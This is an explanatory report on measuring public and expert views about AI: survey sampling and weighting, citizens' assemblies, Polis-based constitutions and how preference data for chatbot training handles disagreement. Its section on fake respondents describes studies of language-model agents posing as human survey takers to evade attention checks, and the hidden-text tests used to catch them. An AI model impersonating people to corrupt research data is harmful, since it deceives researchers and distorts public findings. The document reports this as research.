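Volunteers differ from everyone else, so polling companies choose which volunteers to invite to each survey and weight the answers afterwards. Researchers who want expert opinion usually start from a list of people who have published in the field. Both methods improve on an open invitation, but how much depends on the question and on who doesn't answer.

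### What quotas and weights can fix

People join an *opt-in panel* by signing up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. When a client orders a survey, the panel company invites members until it has filled its *quotas*, such as half men and half women. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public opinion trends in American society* that the biases of such a sample are hard to assess because, unlike in a probability sample, nobody knows a given person's chance of being included.

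Weighting can correct for a panel with too many younger people if its members think like others of their age. Suppose half of a population is under 45, and 60% of the younger half and 40% of the older half support a rule for AI, so overall support is 50%. If 80% of the panel is under 45, the raw result is 56%, and weighting by age brings it down to the correct 50%.

Now suppose that, in both age groups, support for the rule is 10 points higher among people who join panels than among those who don't. The raw result is 66%, and weighting by age lowers it only to 60%. The remaining 10 points of error come from the difference between joiners and non-joiners of the same age, which age weights cannot remove. Weights and quotas both depend on joiners resembling non-joiners within each group.

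Adding quotas helps only if they cover traits related to the answer. Druckman and colleagues note that gender matters a good deal when measuring how confident Americans are that they understand politics, but much less when measuring whether they vote. For AI values, the relevant traits may be how much people use AI or how much they trust companies.

Probability samples have a serious problem with nonresponse. The response rate of the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey on AI that used a panel of randomly selected adults. Of the panel members Pew invited, 87% responded, but the rate falls to 3% after counting people who had refused to join the panel or had dropped out.

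Non-response can bias even a well-run probability survey. In 2024 the American National Election Studies, which uses probability samples, missed the presidential vote by about 5.7 points, and opt-in surveys generally did as well or better. Druckman and colleagues suggest that Trump supporters may be relatively common among people who take surveys regularly. But most studies that compare the two methods find that probability samples estimate a population's views more accurately, and researchers who use these samples at least know whom they tried to reach.

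Random selection also can't make up for a sampling frame that is too narrow. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a monthly survey that invites a random sample of people with personal Claude accounts (Anthropic, 2026). Even if everyone replied, the results would describe only Claude users.

### Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans

Anthropic Public Record, the survey behind the "broad consensus" among Americans, is an unusually large opt-in panel survey. The polling company YouGov questioned members of its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and the responses were weighted by those traits and by state.

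Anthropic defines the survey's population as internet users aged 16 and over, but the weights match the sample to all US residents of that age. An 80-year-old who takes online surveys therefore also represents 80-year-olds who never go online. This probably matters little in the United States. If 5% of residents were offline, including them could change the share who want government involvement in AI from 71% to anywhere between 67.5% and 72.5%. The many internet users who have never joined YouGov's panel are a much larger source of uncertainty.

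The published margin of ±0.6 points covers only random error, but it does account for the precision lost through weighting. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 interviews in most states, whatever their size, so that each would have its own results. New York had the most, with 1,902. California has nearly 12% of the country's people but supplied less than 4% of the interviews, so each Californian respondent has to count more than three times on average. Weights this uneven make the sample less precise, and the margin is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 would give, roughly half the number of people interviewed.

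#### Where the majorities come from

Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were. If the top four of the five answers count as "worried", a majority were worried about three harms: job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%).

The majority worried about misinformation would disappear if about 4% of the people in it had chosen the mildest of the four answers and Anthropic had not counted them as worried. For job loss, the share would have to be about 22%.

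The wording of the question about government has a similar effect. Although 71% want government involvement, a majority supported more than a minimal role in only two of eight areas: privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). The 71% may therefore include people who want very little regulation.

#### When the wrong mix of people matters

If a sample contains too many people of one kind, the error is the size of the excess multiplied by the difference in opinion between those people and everyone else, so it varies by question. In the survey, 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI. If a panel drawn from these two groups had 30% daily users when the true share was 10%, it would understate worry by about 3 points.

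The finding that most Americans want some government involvement doesn't depend much on whether YouGov's panel has too many AI enthusiasts, because support hardly varies with AI use. Anthropic reports 74% support among people who use AI daily both at work and in private life, who make up about 6% of Americans, and 71% among the public. If the panel had 20 percentage points too many of these heavy users, it would overstate public support by only about 0.6 points.

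This test covers only one trait, and it assumes that heavy users on the panel resemble heavy users elsewhere. Trust may be a bigger problem. Only 15% of respondents trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. If people who distrust companies also avoid commercial surveys, the true figure is lower. An evenly divided public could produce 71% support for government involvement only if supporters were about 2.4 times as likely to be in the sample as opponents of the same age, education and so on. That seems unlikely for a question so weakly linked to AI use, so the majority is probably real.

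### Surveys in many countries

Online panels become less representative where fewer people are online. Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults online for Google in 21 countries, including India. For the previous edition, Ipsos (2025) drew on its own panels, partners' panels and *river sampling*, which recruits people while they are browsing other websites. The Indian results therefore describe Indians who use the internet. Hundreds of millions do not, and they tend to be poorer and more rural.

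Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed people face to face in India, Nigeria, Kenya and seven other countries. Across all 25 countries it covered, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. This median gives every country equal weight, so Greece counts as much as India.

The survey with the widest reach is the World Risk Poll, which the polling company Gallup conducts for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. According to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), previous editions have included questions about the risks of AI. In most countries, an interviewer goes to an assigned starting address and visits every third household from there. A computer then picks one member of each household at random.

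| Survey | Countries | Interviews | How people took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Google, 2025 | 21 | About 21,000 | Online |
| Pew, 2025 | 24, plus the United States | 28,333 outside the United States | By phone in 13 countries, face to face in 10, mixed in Australia |
| World Risk Poll, 2025 | 140 | 143,459 | Face to face in 93 countries, by phone in 46, online in China |

Even the World Risk Poll is only partly a probability survey. In China, which has about a sixth of the world's people, it used opt-in panels with quotas. Lloyd's Register Foundation warns readers not to treat the uncertainty figures for such a sample as ordinary margins of error. Elsewhere, the median response rate was 73% in Southern Africa but 3% in Northern and Western Europe, so the results for Sweden or Germany depend far more on assumptions about people who didn't respond than the results for Botswana do.

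Gallup also couldn't ask every question everywhere. In at least seven countries, including Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Tajikistan, it left out a question about how much the government cares about its people. A poll on who should control AI could run into the same limits, and its "global" result would then leave out people living under some of the most restrictive governments.

Gallup is asking about AI in its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. To prepare, it interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom about how they understood draft questions. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that many took "AI" to mean chatbots. Many also resisted a question that made them choose between feeling hopeful and worried. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with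 separate yes-or-no questions about different feelings, because a forced choice would have made mixed feelings look like a division between optimists and pessimists.

The poll doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI about their attitudes to it. This is sensible, but it means the answers describe only people who have heard of AI. If 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 70% of those are worried, the worried respondents represent 42% of all adults.

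Headlines often omit such distinctions. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. But most respondents did not choose AI, and the poll left out most of the world's countries.

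### Fake respondents and answers written by AI

Weighting also assumes that respondents are who they say they are. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published a report claiming that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12%, based on YouGov surveys of 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024. The charity withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*.

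If church attendance had really stayed at 8%, a survey would still have shown 12% if 4.3% of its respondents were fake and all of them claimed to attend. The same share of fakes could move a 71% majority by only about 3 points. Fraud is therefore most dangerous in findings about small groups, such as daily AI users, and it may also be more common there. In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov explains that fraudsters claim to belong to hard-to-reach groups because they expect more surveys and more rewards. YouGov's *Proving our data quality claim* puts fraud in the company's own panel at 0.6% in November 2025, against an average of 16.6% across 12 providers.

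Language models could make fraud cheaper and harder to spot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that took surveys while posing as a person of a given age, education and income. It made typing mistakes, remembered its earlier answers, and passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, a much weaker model than those available now.

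*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common AI agents are among survey respondents. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many agents and few people. One measured typing patterns, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the other five fell between 9% and 20%.

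The suspect answers also changed a result about AI values. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the Mechanical Turk sample and 0.86 in the in-person sample. After the researchers removed the responses that failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

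A failed test doesn't prove that an AI agent took the survey, because some people look up answers or paste in text from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that critics have confused people who get help from AI with agents that take surveys by themselves. They say an agent would also need a believable account history to stay on a well-run panel.

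Survey companies report far fewer actual AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, found rates at or below 1% everywhere except Mechanical Turk, where it flagged 11% to 16% of respondents. Even those looked more like older kinds of bots than language models. The study also found that careless or dishonest humans did far more damage. But Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, and that outsiders can't test the company's detection tool. *The Bots Have Arrived*, by Robinson at CloudResearch, another survey company, reports agents in less than 0.1% of traffic. On CloudResearch's Connect platform, 10.8% of respondents failed at least one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, so most of those who failed were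 probably people, unless CloudResearch is missing a lot of agents.

The better platforms thus still seem to supply mostly human answers, but this depends partly on fake answers costing more than they earn. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed those it attempted, and each survey cost it $6.23 to complete for a payment of $1. That loss would deter someone who wanted the payments, but not someone who wanted to change a poll's result. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 70 fake opponents could cut a 71% majority to 66%, at a running cost of around $440. The hard part would be getting 70 believable accounts onto the panel.

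### Asking AI researchers

In expert surveys, most of the people invited don't reply, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. These surveys still seem easier to do well than panel surveys, because AI researchers are a small group with public email addresses. Researchers also rarely take surveys for the money.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers in May 2024 whether AI could have experiences of its own. The team invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2022, using addresses collected from the web. Of those who received the invitation, 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question. This sampling frame leaves out anyone who entered the field after 2022, researchers at companies that don't publish, and most philosophers and lawyers who work on AI. A majority in this survey would be a majority of people who build AI systems,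 not of people who study AI values.

The invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so people couldn't decide whether to open it based on how they felt about machine consciousness. This is an easy and useful protection against self-selection. People could still leave once they saw the questions, and about 14% of the 582 did not finish.

Other recent surveys had fewer responses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had 111 participants and an estimated response rate of 10%, which is uncertain because some people didn't hear about the survey by email. It notes that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and partly for that reason it separates people in academia, industry and AI safety. This shows whether the three groups disagree, but academics who answered may still differ from academics who didn't. *Expert Survey* (2025),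 on research priorities for making AI reliable and secure, received only 53 responses despite extensive outreach, and recipients may have forwarded the invitation to others. The paper says its results should be treated as one piece of evidence among many.

A conference can do better because it has a complete list of its own reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) surveyed reviewers for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, about policy on using language models to review papers. The organisers had assigned 63.0% of all reviewers to a conservative policy and the rest to a permissive one. Of the 1,281 who answered a question about their assignment, 57.1% named the conservative policy and 33.2% the permissive one. Among those who named either policy, 63.3% named the conservative one, nearly the same as the 63.0% of all reviewers assigned to it.

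This is a check on non-response that few expert surveys have. The two groups were about equally willing to answer, though in both, reviewers with strong opinions about AI may still have been more willing than others. The organisers also excluded the 1% to 2% of reviewers they had caught using language models against the rules. These reviewers probably favoured looser rules, but including them would have changed a result by at most 2 percentage points.

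#### What researchers think other researchers think

People who don't trust a survey might instead ask a few well-connected researchers what the field believes. Michael and colleagues (2022) tested how well researchers know this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of contested statements and predicted how many of their colleagues would agree.

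Some of the predictions were badly wrong. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also overestimated how many of their colleagues valued benchmarks and underestimated how many thought linguistic structure was important. A researcher who reports that "everyone in the field thinks" something may be repeating the opinion of its most visible members.

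The survey reached only about 5% of its target population, so the predictions might have been right about the field and wrong only about the people who answered. But that would explain the whole gap on scaling only if researchers who agreed with the statement were less than a quarter as likely to respond as those who disagreed, which seems too large a difference.

The 2025 World Risk Poll asked the general public a similar question about how serious a threat most others in their country consider climate change. A survey on AI values could ask respondents both what they want and what they think others want, which would show whether people overestimate or underestimate how much they agree with each other.

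## Can a citizens' assembly speak for the public?

Surveys collect whatever opinion a person has, even if they have never thought about the question. Members of a citizens' assembly get time to read, question experts and discuss before giving their opinions. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group can represent people who aren't there.

In May 2026 California invited every resident to give views on AI through its Engaged California programme. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the strongest support, beginning with accountability for AI companies, and attributes the results to "Californians", although every participant chose to join. The organisers of a citizens' assembly instead invite people from a random list, but nearly all of those people decline.

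### From invitation to panel

Organisers usually select the panel in two stages. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people or households, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. The organisers then draw the panel at random from this pool, subject to quotas for traits such as age, gender and education. In Germany, organisers often choose a set of towns first and then invite residents from them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tries to improve this practice.

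Typically only 2% to 5% of those invited are willing to serve, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020; sortition means selection by lot). The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, held in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered for 110 seats.

As in panel surveys, quotas may not correct for people's reasons for volunteering. Suppose that 30% of a population care strongly about AI and that 6% of them accept an invitation, compared with 1.5% of everyone else. Out of 60,000 people invited, 1,080 who care strongly and 630 others volunteer, so those who care strongly make up 63% of the pool. If caring about AI is equally common among men and women and at every age, they also make up about 63% of the volunteers of each sex and age. A panel of 110 with perfect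 quotas for age and sex would give them about 69 seats, compared with 33 if seats matched their share of the population.

An assembly's result can differ from public opinion if people who care strongly about the issue are overrepresented on the panel. Suppose they make up 30% of the population but 62.5% of the panel. If 80% of them support a rule and 40% of everyone else does, support is 52% in the population but 65% on the panel.

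Organisers could add a quota for the attitude itself, but they may not find enough volunteers to fill it. About 6% of the population were "not at all concerned" about climate change, which entitled them to 6.5 of the 110 seats on Climate Assembly UK. A volunteer pool with the same mix as the population would have included about 100 of them, but only four volunteered. A pollster could give four such respondents extra weight, but an assembly can't seat anyone twice. Someone who is unconcerned about the climate but willing to spend several weekends discussing it may also not be typical of the unconcerned.

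### Correcting the lottery

Flanigan and colleagues wanted to give everyone in the population nearly the same chance of a seat, despite the differences in willingness. Their method favours volunteers of the kinds that rarely accept. Suppose that organisers invite *r* people from a population of *n* to fill *k* seats, and that a particular person would accept an invitation with probability *q*. If this person volunteers, the method gives them a chance of about *k*/(*rq*) in the final draw. Their chance of going from the population to the panel is the chance of an invitation, times the chance of accepting it, times the chance in the draw:

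(*r*/*n*) × *q* × *k*/(*rq*) = *k*/*n*

The *q* cancels out, so reluctant and eager people have equal overall chances of a seat. In Climate Assembly UK, the volunteers least likely to accept had an estimated *q* of 0.78%. The method would give each of them about a 24% chance of a seat, compared with about 6% for a volunteer with the average *q* of 2.9%.

Nobody can observe *q*, a person's chance of agreeing to take part if invited, and organisers know the traits only of the people who volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compared the volunteers with 1,915 people from the European Social Survey, which included people who would have refused. They assumed that each trait, such as living in the countryside, adds an independent chance of declining. They found that highly educated, older and urban people were more likely to take part.

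The method works only if everyone has some chance of accepting, the organisers send enough invitations to produce a varied pool, and *q* depends only on traits they have measured. In the example above, organisers who knew the true acceptance rates of 6% and 1.5% could bring the people who care strongly back to 30% of the panel. If they knew only age and sex, they would estimate the same *q* for both groups, and the people who care strongly would still make up 63% of the panel. Flanigan and colleagues left climate concern out of their main analysis because so few unconcerned people had volunteered, and wrote that the organisers would have needed to invite many more people.

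A second method deals with unfairness within the pool. Older software filled a panel one person at a time, checking only that the quotas still looked achievable. This gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, especially those with many traits that were overrepresented in the pool. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a replacement called LEXIMIN. It chooses a set of panels that all meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the volunteer with the second-lowest chance, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel using those probabilities.

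In an assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The old software gave the least favoured volunteer a chance of at most 0.03%, and LEXIMIN raised the minimum to 2.6%. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels and picked one live with lottery machines, so volunteers could check their own chances. But LEXIMIN takes the pool and the quotas as given, so it shares out seats fairly among people who said yes and uses no information about the 95% or more who didn't.

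### Present opinion and considered judgement

Even if everyone invited had accepted, an assembly could finish with different views from the public's because its members have learned things that most people haven't. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin regards this as the purpose of the exercise. He wants to know what the whole population would think "under conditions where it can really consider competing arguments". Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for deliberation on the grounds that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it.

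This is a good argument for taking an assembly's advice seriously, since a considered judgement may well be a better guide to a complicated rule than a first reaction. But if 80% of an assembly supported a rule after a weekend of discussion, it doesn't follow that 80% of the public support it. A company that acts on the assembly's result may face objections from users who took no part in the discussion.

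Fishkin's *Deliberative Polling* measures how deliberation changes people's opinions. Organisers survey a group, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of other events between the surveys.

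#### Meta's Community Forum

Meta used this method with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023 to ask how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes recruitment in the four countries Meta selected: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. YouGov surveyed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited, 1,545 joined the discussions, about 9% of everyone surveyed, and 1,108 of the control group completed the surveys.

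Over a weekend, participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups moderated by a computer program. They and a control group, which had no discussion, rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. In Germany, participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by about 0.7 points, but support in the control group also fell by 0.5 points, and the remaining 0.2 could be chance. Taking part had a clear effect in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points more among participants than in the control group.

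Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries, 144 times in total, and found 30 statistically significant effects. Chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but in most cases any effect was too small to detect, and participants' final ratings mainly reflected what they already thought. It also did not always bring people together. Relative to the control groups, support for having chatbots present the views of international organisations, even when they conflict with local views, rose in Spain and fell in Brazil.

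Because most opinions moved so little, the results depend heavily on who took part. Chang and colleagues call them "generalizable to the general population of each country", citing the participants' demographics and the weighting of their answers. They also found that the participants and the control group had started with similar opinions, although in Germany the two differed significantly on 13 proposals. But everyone in both groups had expressed interest in the forum, so even a perfect match between them wouldn't show that they resembled the two-thirds of survey respondents who weren't interested.

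Some evidence suggests that they did differ. Of the American participants, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas the Pew Research Center had reported in May of that year that few Americans had tried ChatGPT. Support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, was 20 to 30 percentage points higher among American chatbot users than among non-users. If only 30% of Americans were users, their overrepresentation in the sample would have raised support by 6 to 9 points. Weighting by age, gender, education and race would probably have removed only part of that increase.

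A national Deliberative Poll in India lost people at a later stage. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) reports that 1,068 people took a baseline survey, 570 of them entered the treatment and control groups, and only 271 of those completed the survey after deliberation. Before the discussions, participants were most excited about using AI to find information and much less excited about using it for social interaction. The people who dropped out may have had different views by the end from those who stayed, particularly if some left because they disliked the event.

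### What the organiser decides

Organisers choose the question, which limits the answers participants can give. At Meta's next forum, in October 2024, participants discussed "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Someone who doesn't want an agent to be proactive would have to challenge the question before answering it. A group could therefore agree strongly on the best way to do something even if many members would prefer not to do it at all.

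The choice of briefing materials and experts matters too, because most members know little about the subject when they arrive. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes how the French Citizens' Convention for Climate was organized. The prime minister named two co-chairs of a governance committee, and they appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. The committee set the agenda and procedures, and appointed 19 technical and six legal advisers. Citizens had two rotating seats on the committee, and three independent guarantors monitored the convention's impartiality. A different committee could have given the citizens different options to consider, even if this one did not steer the result.

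Outside review can help reduce bias in what an assembly's participants are told. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. *People Shaping AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the forum, says that academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. If the agenda hadn't included that safeguard, the forum might have found only that participants were wary of such tasks.

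One of the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* was where users "see the most value" in agents. That is a natural question for companies that sell agents, but a trade union might have started with a different one. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. This would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but somebody would still have to write the questions and choose the experts.

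### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to propose rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the results. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, which matched the sample to the country's population by age, gender, income and region but could not match it by race (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

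The team also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor answers. It judged that the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% hadn't, and many of them would have had no say in the rules, even though a chatbot might later affect them.

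#### How Polis finds agreement

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on. The team wrote the first 21 statements, and each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements.

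The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical person voted on roughly one statement in seven. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which is the number of votes divided by the number of submitted statements instead of the number of people. Polis estimates support for a statement from the people who voted on it and does not count an unseen statement as a disagreement. This is reasonable if the people who voted resemble those who didn't. That resemblance is less certain for statements that arrived late, because people who had already finished never saw them.

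Polis then places people who vote alike near one another on a map and divides the map into opinion groups, in this case two, with 708 and 386 members. For each statement, the tool estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies the probabilities to get a *group-aware consensus* score. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. If 95% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants support the statement.

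The lowest score among the chosen statements was 0.723. To reach it, a statement needs about 85% support in both groups, or at least 72% in one if everyone in the other agrees. That is a demanding standard, but it resulted from a target number of ideas, not from a definition of consensus. The team took the highest-scoring statements until they contained 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution for Claude. The score also depends on the number of groups. With three groups, 85% support in each would give only 0.61.

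*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form their own group. If one in ten people in each group rejected a statement, however strongly, the statement would still score 0.81 and enter the constitution.

#### What the participants agreed on

Agreement was high, with a median score of 0.70 across all 275 statements, and on most statements one side far outnumbered the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". The data can't show this directly, because Polis formed the groups from voting patterns and the team chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group. Many statements were also easy to accept, such as "AI should be respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on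 a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that they didn't ask participants what the model should do when principles conflict.

The participants also voted without discussing the statements, so the result is closer to an unusually flexible survey than to an assembly's considered judgement. And the moderators decided which statements were relevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model couldn't report anything. This was sensible for training a model in 2023, but it removed a question people might have disagreed on.

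About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. Yet its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 points less representative of American opinion across the political spectrum. The team thinks this was because the model declined to give an opinion more often, which a public that values impartiality might want.

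### Looking for proposals that everyone can accept

OpenAI funded a wider range of experiments in 2023, giving $100,000 to each of ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave in general. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. A single vote may therefore record a temporary opinion, although discussion might produce more stable ones.

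The Collective Dialogues team worked with American participants to produce policy guidelines, including on vaccine information, that all had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. This is strong evidence that such guidelines exist, but the team designed its process to find proposals that opposing groups would support, so the figure doesn't measure how much Americans agree about vaccine information in general. Every session also included a small group that strongly believed AI assistants should not refuse to answer certain questions, and majority voting produced results that this group strongly opposed.

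A recent assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had the narrower task of advising the county government on its own use of AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 randomly selected residents who met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus". Even if nobody had declined to take part, an evenly divided vote among 40 members would have a margin of error of about 15 points. A vote of 30 to 10 would be fairly good evidence that most residents would support a recommendation after the same three weekends, but poor evidence that three-quarters would.

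## Whose agreement do preference datasets record?

The 40 residents who advised Snohomish County knew that they were helping to set rules for AI. About 40 contractors also shaped InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but they did so by comparing responses, and OpenAI trained the model to produce more of what they preferred. Each choice shows only that one person liked one of the available responses better than another on that day, although developers sometimes treat such choices as evidence of what people want from AI.

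### From comparisons to a single score

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, describes the usual process, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). An annotator reads a prompt and ranks two or more responses. The developer splits each ranking into pairs, so four responses give six pairs, and usually drops the ties. It then trains a *reward model*, a program that gives any response a numerical score. Training adjusts the scores until the responses that annotators preferred tend to score higher. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

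P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 100 people compare two responses to a question about abortion. Sixty prefer response A, which summarises both sides, and 40 prefer response B, which declines to discuss the subject. The formula fits these votes best when A scores about 0.41 more than B (the natural logarithm of 60/40). At this stage, anyone could still calculate the 60% from the difference in scores.

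The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. A setting, *β*, controls how strongly the training penalises straying. If the chatbot used to give A and B equally often, and never anything else, training that fully achieved this goal would make the odds of it giving A 1.5^(1/*β*) to 1. When *β* is 1, users see A 60% of the time. When *β* is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, which turns the 60–40 split into one where users see A 98% of the time.

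If the developer first replaces the 100 votes with a majority label, the split disappears even earlier. The dataset then records that A beat B, exactly as it would if all 100 people had chosen A.

The score gap also can't show why people split. There may be two camps with firm views, or 100 people who all lean slightly towards A and choose it six times in ten. Or 80 people may have clicked at random while the other 20 all chose A, in which case everyone with an opinion agreed.

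Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. This method still pushes the chatbot towards the responses that annotators preferred.

### What happens to the disagreements

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how much the handling of disagreement matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. In about 85% of cases, people who rated the same response gave different ratings.

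Complete agreement among three people is a strict test, so a high rate of failure doesn't necessarily mean deep division. Even if half of a population gave the same rating and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, three randomly chosen people would fail to agree completely about 87% of the time.

Ali and colleagues then trained models on different versions of the toxicity ratings. One version kept every rating, one used the majority's rating, and one used the average, which can be a neutral score that no rater gave. Another dropped every response on which raters disagreed, so the remaining data shows perfect agreement.

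Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The models were fairly small, so the effect may differ in size in leading chatbots, but the result suggests that discarding disagreement can leave models more toxic.

### What developers disclose about annotators

Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The most detailed information about annotators comes from two projects in 2022.

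OpenAI hired the InstructGPT contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. About 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI selected them partly for how closely their rankings and their judgements of sensitive content matched those of its researchers. If the contractors later agreed with one another or with OpenAI, this selection would be part of the reason.

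Anthropic's annotators for a 2022 project were all in the United States, and 68% were white. Anthropic did not screen them for agreement, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But it left out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference, so the remaining data make the annotators look more decisive than they were.

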